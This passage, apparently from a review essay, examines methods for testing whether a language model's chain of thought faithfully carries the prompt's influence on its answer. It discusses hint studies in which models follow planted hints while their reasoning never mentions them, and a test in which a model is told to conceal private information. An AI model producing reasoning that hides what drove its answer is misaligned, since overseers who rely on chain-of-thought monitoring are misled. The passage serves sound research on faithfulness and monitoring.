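In the version for text, two prompts p and p′ take the place of the two histories, and the chain of thought takes the place of the intermediate predictions. Write C_p for the distribution of chains that the model writes after prompt p, and A_p for the distribution of its answers. If C is a Markovian carrier, the probability of an answer given a chain is some W(a | c) that does not depend on the prompt, so

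A_p(a) = Σ C_p(c) W(a | c)

with the sum running over all chains c. The same W applies to p′. Since W is a channel, the data-processing inequality gives

TV(A_p, A_p′) ≤ TV(C_p, C_p′)

The request for an answer in French violates the inequality as strongly as possible if the model writes the same arithmetic with or without the request. The distance between the chains is then 0, while the distance between the answers is 1.

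Experimenters rarely know the distribution of whole chains, so they may be tempted to use a feature of the text instead. Suppose the feature is whether a chain contains a second check of the calculation. The check appears in 60 percent of chains after prompt p and 50 percent after p′, while the final answer is "yes" in 90 percent of runs after p and 30 percent after p′. The distance is 0.10 for the feature and 0.60 for the answer, so the best success rate for guessing the prompt rises from 0.55 with the feature to 0.80 with the answer.

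If the feature were the only thing that reached the answer, there would be a probability u of "yes" for chains with the second check and a probability v for chains without it, such that

0.6u + 0.4v = 0.9
0.5u + 0.5v = 0.3

The only solution is u = 3.3 and v = −2.7, which are not probabilities, so the prompt must have affected the answer through something other than the feature. This could be a direct effect of the prompt or another part of the chain. For example, the last line might read "so the answer is yes" in 90 percent of the chains after p and 30 percent after p′, and the model might copy it. The prompt would then affect the answer only through the chain, and the inequality would hold for whole chains because the distance between them would be at least 0.60.

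Refuting the carrier claim requires showing that the chains are hard to tell apart, which takes an upper bound on the distance between them. A feature gives only a lower bound, because computing it from a chain is itself a channel, so the distance between features cannot exceed the distance between chains.

The same applies to features that a language model extracts. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses a judge model to label whether each chain never refers to a planted cue, refers to it without using it, or uses it to reach the answer. If these labels differed less between two prompts than the answers did, they would be missing whatever caused the extra difference in the answers. The chain might still contain it, in a form that the judge was not asked to detect. The result would be evidence against reading chains in this way, but it would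 not show that the prompt had influenced the answer without going through the chain.

### Why whole chains leave the test almost powerless

The obvious remedy is to compare whole chains, but long texts from different prompts are usually very easy to tell apart. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), full reasoning took an average of about 2,391 tokens per problem. Suppose that each token provided only as much evidence as the feature above, such as a type of word that appears with probability 0.60 after one prompt and 0.50 after the other, independently of the other tokens. For n such tokens,

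TV ≥ 1 − Bⁿ

where B = √(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.995 measures how much the two distributions overlap at a single token. For 2,391 tokens, Bⁿ is about 0.000005, and the best guesser would name the wrong prompt fewer than three times in a million. Even if only one token in ten carried any evidence, the distance would be at least 0.70, which is already more than the 0.60 between the answers. Tokens in real text depend on one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but small differences accumulate in the same way as long as new tokens keep adding evidence.

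When the distance between the chains is 1, the inequality only requires the distance between the answers to be at most 1, which is always true. Using a different distance or a biased coin does not help, because a guesser who can identify the prompt with certainty from the chain cannot do any better under either change.

Attempts to reconstruct prompts from a model's output give some idea of how much evidence about the prompt the output contains. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict text backwards, from a response to its prompt, and reports reconstructions closer to the original than those of earlier methods. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), however, states that no existing method reliably recovers the exact input from the output text alone. The guesser in the backflow test has an easier task, because it only has to choose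 between two known prompts.

Many chains also end by stating an answer. If the model always repeats that answer, A is a function of C, and the inequality holds however the model reached it. The test can therefore detect a violation only in unusual cases, where the chains are nearly the same after both prompts but the answers are not. Very short or formulaic chains might qualify, as might the arithmetic in the French example.

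Following the chain as it grows doesn't help either. Deleting the last few tokens of a text is a channel, so two partial chains can never be easier to tell apart than the longer chains that contain them. The distance between the chains can therefore stay level or rise but never fall, which rules out a revival. A rise proves that the next token depends on the prompt beyond what the earlier tokens convey, but this is normal for a language model, which can attend to its prompt at every step.

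#### Chains that restate the prompt

Conditional mutual information, I(P; A | C), has the same weakness, because it is zero whenever the chain copies the prompt. Suppose a model copies its prompt into the chain but does not use the copy, and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after one prompt and 0.3 after another. The chain has no influence on the answer, yet I(P; A | C) is zero. The backflow test also misses the problem, because the distance falls from 1 for the chains to 0.6 for the answers.

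Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) made this point about causal diagrams in general in *Quantifying causal influences*. If one variable is a copy of another, its mutual information with an effect, conditional on the other variable, is zero even if it strongly influences the effect. They consider it natural for a measure of causal strength to be at least as large as the conditional mutual information. A positive I(P; A | C) is therefore evidence of a direct influence, but a value of zero is compatible with an influence of any size. Their own measure is how much the joint distribution changes when an intervention removes the causal link.

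Long chains cause much the same problem even without copying. A particular chain of 2,000 tokens will hardly ever occur twice in a collection of recorded runs, let alone after two different prompts. Without such pairs, the records provide no direct evidence about whether the prompt still affects the answer once the chain is fixed. Grouping similar chains would provide pairs to compare, but only by reducing each chain to a few features again.

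### When a coarse description looks like memory

The difficulty with features is an instance of a general fact about Markov processes. If we divide the states of such a process into groups and record only which group it is in, the recorded process need not be Markovian. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives a theorem by Kemeny and Snell that the grouped process is Markovian for every starting distribution exactly when the grouping is strongly lumpable, which means that all the states in a group have the same probability of moving into any given group. *Perspective* (2024), a discussion of systems observed at coarse resolution, describes memory as the usual result of observing only some function of a system, except when that function follows just the system's slowest-changing parts.

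Coarse recording can also produce a revival. Smirne, Stabile and Vacchini (2012), in *Signatures of non-Markovianity in classical single-time probability distributions*, applied the revival test to ordinary random processes, using total variation distance under the name Kolmogorov distance. In one of their examples, a system jumps back and forth between two sites. Before each jump it has to complete several stages, each of which ends at random with the same constant rate λ, but the observer sees only the site. Solving their equations for two stages per jump gives the distance between a system that started at one site and a system that started at the other:

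D(t) = e^(−λt) |cos λt + sin λt|

This falls from 1 to 0 at λt ≈ 2.4 and then rises to 0.043 at λt ≈ 3.1. Later rises are much smaller, and Smirne and colleagues give 0.045 for the sum of all the rises. With one stage per jump there is no rise, and with more than three stages the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

This system has no external environment. An observer who records only the site sees a revival because the record omits the stage, which also affects when the next jump happens. If the observer recorded both the site and the stage, the process would be Markov and the distance would never rise.

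*Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) points out that ignoring an environment is a special form of coarse-graining, in which the discarded part of the state belongs to something else. A revival in the recorded variable therefore can't show whether the missing information was in a hidden environment or in an unrecorded part of the system itself. Physicists often have no access to the rest of the state, but with a chain of thought, the discarded part may be text that nobody scored, which the experimenter can go back and read.

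### Answers forced along the way

The same problem affects a measurement that researchers already use to follow a model's reasoning. They stop the model partway through its chain of thought and make it answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the chain after a given step, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and supplies the opening words of an answer. Repeating this after every step gives a sequence of forced answers, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forces an answer 100 times after each sentence to estimate the distribution of answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reads the model's probabilities for four answer options directly.

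If the distance between the forced answers for two prompts, calculated at each step, falls and then rises, that does not show that information has returned from outside the text, as an invented example illustrates. One prompt asks whether 391 is prime and the other asks about 397. The model tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and writes down each result.

| Point at which the model must answer | Probability of "prime" for 391 | Probability of "prime" for 397 | Distance |
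|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After dividing by the primes up to 13 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| After dividing by 17 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

No prime up to 13 divides either number, so the forced answers become identical. Then the model finds that 391 is 17 times 23, and the answers separate almost completely. The distance has fallen and risen again, but no information was missing from the text, because each chain mentions its number from the first line. A guesser who could read the chains would have identified the prompt correctly throughout.

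The state is the prompt together with everything written so far. A forced answer is only a random function of that text, so it is an error to treat it as the state that determines the next forced answer. For forced answers to form a Markov process, any two texts that give the same answer probabilities at one step would also have to give the same probabilities at the next. The texts about 391 and 397 both give 0.85 at one step, but their probabilities then differ.

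In the example, the distance also ends far above its starting value of 0.20. *Lecture notes on classical and quantum non-Markovianity* (2026) explains that in a process with memory, the distance between two histories can rise again but cannot exceed its initial value. This holds when the evolution from the observed starting state is a fixed channel. The limit does not apply to forced answers, because the reasoning starts from two different prompts, whose distance is 1, not from the guesses the model would have made about them.

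Late rises of this sort are probably common when a problem requires calculation. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that eventually answered correctly had the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and accuracy climbed steadily as the chain grew. For two problems with different correct answers, the forced answers would therefore become easier to tell apart as the chain grew. *Thought Anchors* finds that sentences that carry out a calculation change the forced answers most, but adds that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations. A sudden change in the forced answer therefore shows when the model can use some information, possibly well after that information entered the text.

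A plain transformer that keeps all its tokens could produce every number in the table, even though it has no hidden state apart from rounding effects. A revival in forced answers is therefore evidence of hidden state only if the experimenter can rule out the visible text as its source in some other way.

### Fixing the text

The causal break provides one. The experimenter places the same chain of thought c after both prompts, so the distance between the visible chains is zero by construction. The direct effect for that chain is

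E(c) = TV(Pr(A | p, c), Pr(A | p′, c))

Any value above zero refutes the carrier claim for these two prompts and this chain, provided both prompts could have produced the chain. If one of them never would, a value above zero still shows that the prompt influences the answer, but the carrier claim doesn't cover such cases. The experimenter doesn't need to estimate a distribution over chains or decide which features matter. For the model that copies its prompt and ignores the copy, inserting the same text after both prompts gives a direct effect of 0.6, which neither the backflow test nor the conditional mutual information detected.

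The distance has to be computed for each chain before averaging over chains. Janzing and colleagues give an example with three binary variables in which Y is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match. If Z is a fair coin, changing X reverses Y for each value of Z but leaves the overall frequency of Y = 1 at one half. A hint could likewise make "yes" more likely after some chains and less likely after others, leaving the average answer unchanged even though E(c) is positive for each chain.

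Direct effects also limit how large a violation of the backflow inequality can be. Adding and subtracting the answers that chains from p would produce if they followed p′ gives

TV(A_p, A_p′) ≤ TV(C_p, C_p′) + average of E(c)

where the average is over the chains that the model writes after p. If the distance between whole chains were 0.10 and the distance between answers 0.60, the direct effect would have to average at least 0.50. The reverse does not hold, since the direct effect can be large when the backflow test finds nothing. When an experimenter is able to insert text, the causal break is therefore the more informative test.

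Inserting text is also simpler than replacing the state of a qubit. In physics, the environment may differ depending on whether the system reached a state by itself or an experimenter put it there. A plain transformer computes the same stored activations from the same tokens, so apart from rounding, the answer doesn't depend on whether the model produced the chain or the experimenter pasted it in. A direct effect of the prompt on the answer still doesn't prove that there is hidden state, because the model can attend to the prompt in each run. To look for hidden state, an experimenter would have to keep the entire text identical, including the prompt, and vary only the stored activations.

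#### The closest published experiment

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, fixes the text in this way, although without a question or an answer. The experiments place the same Wikipedia passage after two different prompts and measure the difference between the model's internal vectors as the passage continues. Xiang explains that if the model wrote freely, the two prompts would lead to different texts, and a difference in the vectors could then come from memory of the prompt or just from the model's response to the text.

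The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, so a passage ten times as long reduced the difference by a factor of about 3.5 to 5. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference between two sentences that differed in one word. The main cause is dilution, since the prompt makes up a smaller share of the tokens the model can attend to as the text grows.

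Xiang also proves a bound on the direct effect for the next token. For prompts of at most P tokens and a model with L layers, the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions is at most a constant times

P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

provided that the vectors entering the model's normalisation steps stay away from zero. This goes to zero as the text grows, but Xiang states that the constant is too large for the bound to be informative at any length measured in trained models. For the smallest one, with a 30-token prompt, the text would have to be far longer than 300 million tokens. The bounds for successive tokens also add up without limit, so the theorem does not exclude a gradual influence of the prompt over a long chain.

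The measured decay is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts. Attending to the prompt would not have helped the model predict them, whereas attending to a question does help a model answer it. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to the same poem after different prompts. The curve it fits allows part of the difference to persist however long the text becomes.

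Xiang's other experiment shows why it can help to fix the text as well as compare what a model writes freely. When a small Qwen model wrote freely, a simple classifier using only word counts from the last 32 tokens could still identify the prompt's language 81 percent of the time after 512 tokens. The classifier could no longer detect whether the prompt had been changed by one word, paraphrased or switched to another genre. For language, it reached 84 percent on Pythia-160m, a model about a third of the size. But when Xiang fixed the text, the trace of the prompt's language in Pythia's internal vectors faded at a similar rate to the trace of a one-word change. Xiang concludes that the language persists because each new token continues a text already written in it. The classifier's failure to detect the other changes is less informative, because word counts from 32 tokens are a coarse measure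 of the text and the earlier tokens may still have identified the prompt.

Testing the carrier claim itself requires measuring the answer after a chain of thought that is relevant to the question. To do this, *Thought Branches* (2025) takes chains that a model wrote with a hint in the prompt and places them after the same question without the hint.

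## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is held fixed and the prompt is changed?

In an ordinary run, a prompt can affect the answer both directly and through the chain of thought. An experimenter can separate the two effects by taking a chain that the model wrote after one prompt and placing it after another.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the cause is a change in the prompt and the mediator is the chain of thought. Let p be a question and p′ the same question with a hint that points to one of the answer options. Let c and c′ be the chains that the model writes after p and p′, and let h(p, c) be the probability it gives to the hinted answer after prompt p and chain c. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought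 Really Not Explainability?*, use two definitions that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

NDE = average of [h(p′, c) − h(p, c)]
NIE = average of [h(p, c′) − h(p, c)]

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect on the answer of adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of swapping in the reasoning the model wrote with the hint while leaving the hint out of the prompt. Both are averaged over questions.

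Suppose that the probabilities of the hinted answer are as follows.

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The NDE is 0.20 and the NIE is 0.40, but the total effect of the hint is 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is an interaction, since the hint has more influence when the chain already leans towards the hinted answer. With the second chain, adding the hint to the prompt raises the probability by 0.40, twice the NDE. An overseer checking a real exchange that contains a hint reads this second chain, so the NDE can understate the influence the overseer needs to know about.

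An experimenter can pair either of two prompts with the reasoning a language model wrote for either one, and can run all four combinations. A medical researcher cannot give a patient a drug and keep the patient's blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug, and so has to estimate the results of such combinations indirectly.

A non-zero NDE, like a non-zero E(c), refutes the carrier claim if both prompts could have produced the chain. The claim can still be false when the NDE is zero, because the NDE covers only one answer option and averages signed differences, which can cancel out. E(c) is at least as large as the change in any one option's probability.

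### From altered questions to planted hints

Early tests kept the prompt fixed and altered the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains or replaced them with filler such as ellipses, then checked whether the answer changed. These tests show whether the chain affects the answer, but not what the prompt contributes once the chain is fixed.

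In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) tested how twelve models' accuracy changed when either the question or the reasoning chain was swapped for an altered version. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, and filtered the results by hand. They then combined original and altered questions with original and altered chains. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points when the chain was swapped and by 1 point when the question was swapped. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 points with a swapped chain and by 30 with a swapped question. In its responses, GPT-4 often judged the substituted steps to be wrong and went on to reason correctly.

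These effects are hard to interpret because changing the question can change the correct answer. If the question switches from Vulcan to Neptune and the model answers the new question, the result counts as a direct effect even though it is not an error. For most of the models, the chains also came from GPT-4 rather than the model under test. Later studies kept the question the same, added a hint that should not matter, and used each model's own chains. They also tracked answer probabilities, which can reveal an influence too small to change the answer.

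### When the chain never mentions the hint

Zaman and Srivastava wanted to know whether a chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still transmit the hint's effect. They tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on two sets of school science questions (OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy) and one set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). They repeated part of the work on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

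Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. The professor hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that option. The metadata hint gave that option as the answer in XML, a format for labelling data. In the third hint, black squares marked the correct option in four worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself.

The hints differed greatly in strength. Out of 500 OpenbookQA questions, Gemma switched to the hinted answer 488 times with the metadata hint, 292 times with the professor hint and 27 times with the black-squares hint. When the small models switched, about 80 percent or more of their chains did not acknowledge the hint, and almost none acknowledged the metadata or black-squares hints. For the mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava used chains that never mentioned the hint.

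| Hint | Which effect on the hinted answer was larger (small models) |
|---|---|
| Professor | Direct for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy; indirect for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA; often similar elsewhere |
| Metadata | Direct in most cases |
| Black squares | Indirect in most cases |

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Swapping in a silent chain also lowered the combined probability of the other options, and here some direct effects were not distinguishable from zero. Among the larger models, the indirect effect of the professor hint was significant for Llama-3.3-70B on both datasets and for Qwen on StrategyQA. Qwen could not be tested this way on OpenbookQA because all its chains contained words from the hint. With the metadata hint, Qwen's indirect effect was negative, meaning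 the chains it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that silent chains are not purely after-the-fact justifications, since they change the answer. The text does have this effect, but the model could still have written it to justify an answer it had already chosen. Suppose the model settles on the hinted option as soon as it reads the prompt, then writes an argument for it that ends "so the answer is B". If this chain is placed after a prompt without the hint, it will push the answer towards B and produce a large indirect effect. The chain then transmits the hint's influence, as the carrier claim requires, without mentioning the hint.

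The non-zero direct effects are the evidence against the carrier claim, and another result for the metadata hint agrees. Zaman and Srivastava replaced silent chains with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B on OpenbookQA, this changed the answer in only 1 of 471 cases, so the prompt was nearly always enough on its own. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy with the black squares, it changed the answer in 58 of 95 cases.

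### Masks and gradients

Planted hints test only for influences the experimenter has thought of. Jia and colleagues propose measures that need no hints and apply to any task. They ask that a chain be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that the prompt adds nothing further; and necessary, meaning that changing the chain changes the answer.

Two of their measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions u and v over the answers:

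D_KL(u ‖ v) = Σ u(a) log(u(a) / v(a))

The measure of difference between two distributions is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The distributions to compare come from masking part of the model's attention. One mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt, which gives p(A | C). The other stops them from attending to the chain, which gives p(A | P). Two further measures use gradients. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the vector that enters the model for token t. It measures how much a tiny change to that vector would alter the probability of the answer.

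| Property | Measure | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H_q(A \| C), the uncertainty of a separate model q about the answer, given the chain | Low |
| Completeness | KL-DE = D_KL(p(A \| P, C) ‖ p(A \| C)) | Low |
| Completeness | Grad-DE = sum of g_t over the prompt ÷ sum over all tokens | Low |
| Necessity | KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A \| P, C) ‖ p(A \| P)) | High |
| Necessity | Grad-Nec = sum of g_t over the chain ÷ sum over all tokens | High |

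Jia and colleagues tested these measures on two models with difficult science questions from the GPQA test, keeping only cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so 89.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3 percent. Qwen's chains also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. KL-Nec gave the opposite ranking, and the difference was statistically significant.

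A possible reason is that when a model is open about the hint, the hint appears in both the prompt and the chain. If the mask hides the chain, the model can still follow the hint in the prompt, so the answer changes little and KL-Nec is small. Jia and colleagues do not give this explanation, but they conclude that KL-Nec alone is an unreliable measure of faithfulness.

The check is a weak test of the measures that passed. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would pass half the time. The check also compares each measure with whether the chain mentions the hint, which Zaman and Srivastava argue is different from whether the chain reflects what produced the answer.

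Another problem with KL-DE is that the same change in probability gives a larger value when the model is almost certain of its answer. Suppose that masking the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.46 in one model and from 0.99 to 0.90 in another. The total variation distance is 0.09 in both cases. The KL divergence is 0.016 nats in the first and 0.071 in the second, more than four times as large, because it is calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities. Jia and colleagues found this confounding in a model they trained to repair code. Its KL-DE rose and fell with the entropy of its answers, whereas Grad-DE changed more smoothly, so they rely mainly on gradients.

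Gradients are also limited because they describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing a hint is a large change. Grad-DE is a share of a total, so a longer chain can lower it just by adding terms to the sum. Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

### Why a mask is not the same as removing the prompt

The mask still lets the chain attend to the prompt, so the model can draw on more than the chain, although the notation p(A | C) suggests otherwise.

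Two layers are enough for information from the prompt to reach the answer through the chain, even if it appears nowhere in the chain's text. In the first layer, the chain's tokens attend to the prompt, and their vectors take in some of its content. In the second, the answer attends to the chain and picks up that content from those vectors. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of such content when they translated the output of attention layers into words. Even in chains that never mentioned the Stanford professor in the hint, words from the hint were among the five most likely at some positions.

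The request for an answer in French illustrates the difference. The chain is the same arithmetic with or without the request, and three procedures give different results:

- With the mask, the model may still answer "quatre cent huit", because the vectors for the arithmetic can carry the request. KL-DE is then zero.
- If the experimenter deletes the prompt and re-encodes the chain alone, nothing in the input mentions French, so the model has no reason to answer in it.
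- If the experimenter replaces the prompt with one that asks for English and re-encodes everything, the answer changes to English. The direct effect is 1.

The mask can therefore miss a direct effect completely. Changing the prompt while holding the reasoning text fixed detects the effect, because the new prompt alters both what the answer attends to and the vectors of the chain. Grad-DE also covers both routes, since a tiny change to a prompt token spreads through the vectors of the chain too.

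A mask can also change the answer for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. A model that has always had access to its prompt while answering may perform worse when the mask blocks that access, and KL-DE will include this disruption. Deleting the prompt carries the same risk, because a chain with no question before it is unusual text. Neither procedure gives the Pr(A | C) of the carrier claim, which is an average over the prompts that could have led to the chain. Jia and colleagues use the same mask in one of their training methods, so the trained model can still draw on the prompt through the chain's vectors.

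### Removing one step at a time

Another group of tests keeps the prompt fixed and changes one step of the reasoning. These tests examine the indirect route in more detail, and researchers often use them to decide whether a model needs its reasoning at all.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on tasks ranging from film reviews to medical questions. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and counted how often it gave the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their score is

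necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On school mathematics, necessity was 87.5 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4. On film reviews, it was 88.3 percent for o4-mini and 0.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps.

A low necessity can also mean that the chain contains the same information more than once. If a model works out 17 times 24 by two methods and gets 408 both times, deleting a step from one calculation leaves the other intact. The necessity of every step is then zero, even if the model relied on both.

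Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out with a bound, but they read the inequality backwards. They reason that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, the necessity can be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.001 on film reviews, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for a simple judgement. The bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes, so the result is compatible with two.

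Their results for Kimi-K2.5 suggest that a model can depend on its reasoning even when the individual steps score low on necessity. On mathematics, the model was right 2 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 96 percent of the time when it reasoned first, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. Given only one sentence of the reasoning, it recovered the answer 91 percent of the time. Most single sentences seem unlikely to help that much unless the model kept reasoning after the sentence it was given. If it did, the test partly measured Kimi's ability to repair a damaged chain of reasoning.

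Deleting a step but keeping the later ones creates another difficulty, because a later step may already contain the deleted step's result. In the chain "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, 340 plus 68 is 408", deleting the second step leaves 68 in the third, so the answer survives. In mediation analysis terms, the test measures only the step's direct effect on the answer and misses its effect through the rest of the chain.

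Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this by replacing a step and having a model rewrite everything after it. They then discard a step if replacing it seldom prevents a valid solution. In one set-up with school mathematics problems, this cut the average chain from 114 words to 27, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 percent. The procedure uses the known correct answer, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better. But because so much of an ordinary chain can be superfluous, it is unsurprising that the average step has low necessity.

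#### Testing a step with its backups damaged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address redundancy by testing each step twice. They alter the numbers in a step slightly, force an answer straight after it, and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. If Δ₁ and Δ₀ are the two changes, the step's True-Thinking Score is

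½ (|Δ₁| + |Δ₀|)

In a summary of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues compare steps to the logical terms "and" and "or". An "and" step works only together with the earlier steps, so altering it matters when those steps are intact. An "or" step is an alternative to the earlier steps, such as a second calculation, so altering it matters only when they are damaged. Suppose altering a second calculation lowers the probability of 408 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the first calculation is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.05 when the first is damaged. The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.65) = 0.33, whereas a test that used only the intact chain would give 0.01.

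Many steps still scored close to zero on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share with a score of 0.005 or less was nearly 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps together in Nemotron3-Super-120B and kept most of the accuracy. If those steps had scored low only because they could substitute for one another, removing them all at once should have reduced accuracy more.

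The score does not account for the prompt as a backup for the written reasoning. A model that can solve the problem directly from the question may disregard a step whether or not the earlier steps are damaged. Because the prompt stays the same, none of these tests measures its direct effect on the answer. A hint in the prompt can still influence the answer even when every step in the chain is necessary.

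### Chains the model would not have written

All of these methods give the model text it did not write under those conditions. A chain about Vulcan makes little sense after a question about Neptune, and a proof with a missing line may look like a mistake to correct. The model's reaction may then be weak evidence of how it treats its own reasoning. GPT-4, for example, rejected the substituted mathematics steps, which reduced the measured indirect effect.

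Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they must assume the model treats the shortened chain as genuine. To support this assumption, they point out that shuffling the sentences gives results consistent with deleting one. But a model that notices and repairs a gap might also notice and repair a shuffled order, so agreement between the two tests does not rule out this kind of compensation.

This problem affects hint studies less, particularly when they use silent chains, because a chain that never mentions a professor can plausibly follow a question with or without the professor's opinion. The problem returns when the hint is very strong. To measure the direct effect of the metadata hint, Zaman and Srivastava place a chain written without the hint after a prompt that contains it. Such a chain would normally argue for the model's original answer, but Gemma nearly always abandoned that answer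 on OpenbookQA when it saw the metadata, so it would rarely have written such a chain with the hint in view. The large direct effect may partly reflect how the model resolves a conflict that seldom arises in its own output. The black squares seldom changed the answer, so most of the chains in that test would have fitted either prompt.

A language model assigns a probability to any text after any prompt, so experimenters can check how well the reasoning fits the new prompt. They could look for individual tokens or sentences that become very unlikely after the switch. This proposal follows from the definition of the carrier claim and is not an established procedure. Requiring the whole chain to be about equally probable after both prompts would be too strict, because small differences accumulate over many tokens. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each token has a feature with probability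 0.60 after one prompt and 0.50 after the other. A typical chain of 2,391 tokens from the first prompt would then be about e⁴⁸ times less probable after the second, although each token would on average be only 2 percent less probable.

It also helps to run all four combinations of prompt and chain. If the hint has a direct effect whether the chain was written with or without it, mismatched text is a less convincing explanation, because the chain written with the hint came from the hinted prompt. That chain could still fit the prompt without the hint poorly, so the probabilities are still worth checking.

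### When the model ought to reread the prompt

A direct effect is often harmless, as with the request for French. Suppose a chain concludes that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If one prompt lists Canberra as option B and another lists it as option D, the correct answer changes from B to D while the chain stays the same. A model that answers both prompts correctly has a direct effect of 1, and a model with no direct effect could not reliably get both right.

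The carrier claim still fails in such cases, but the size of a direct effect is hard to interpret until one knows which part of the prompt caused it. Hint studies address this by comparing two prompts that differ only in the hint. The model can reread the question and the options equally well in both, so any remaining difference in the answers is due to the hint. KL-DE's mask instead hides the question, the options and the hint together, so a model that only looks back to find the right letter can receive a poor score.

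Even using a hint may be reasonable. Jia and colleagues train models on arithmetic problems in which the professor's guess is correct three times out of four, so the guess is evidence about the answer. An overseer can still object to a chain that leaves the guess out.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, let the model reread the question as much as it likes and examine only how it uses its own earlier steps. They have another language model read the chain and pick out the smallest set of steps that, together with the question, justifies the answer. Call these steps S and the remaining steps R. The information that the chain provides about the answer then splits into two parts:

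I(A; S, R | P) = I(A; S | P) + I(A; R | P, S)

The first part comes from the steps that appear to support the answer, and the second from steps that appear irrelevant to it. Liu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the second part divided by the total. They calculate this ratio for each step of the chain and for the whole response. For a single response, they estimate the parts by comparing the model's token probabilities when it is given all the steps, only the supporting ones, or none. Different models gave largely the same results for which steps support which.

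In a test of the measure, Qwen3-30B received private information and an instruction not to acknowledge it in its reasoning. In one condition the information was the answer from the model's earlier response, endorsed by an expert, and in another it was an outline of the solution. The table gives unfaithfulness in percent, first for the answer and then for the whole response.

| Dataset | Nothing added | Private answer | Private outline |
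|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 / 17.7 | 5.0 / 17.2 | 3.4 / 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 2.9 / 19.7 | 6.2 / 19.6 | 4.0 / 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 5.5 / 26.0 | 7.7 / 24.2 | 6.1 / 32.8 |

The private answer raised the score for the answer on all three datasets, and the outline raised the score for the whole response, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. But every term in the formula is conditioned on the prompt, so the measure cannot show how much the prompt influenced the answer. If a model took its answer entirely from a private hint and ignored its reasoning, both parts would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The rise after a private answer is an indirect sign of the prompt's influence. It could occur because the answer depends less on the supporting steps, which shrinks the total.

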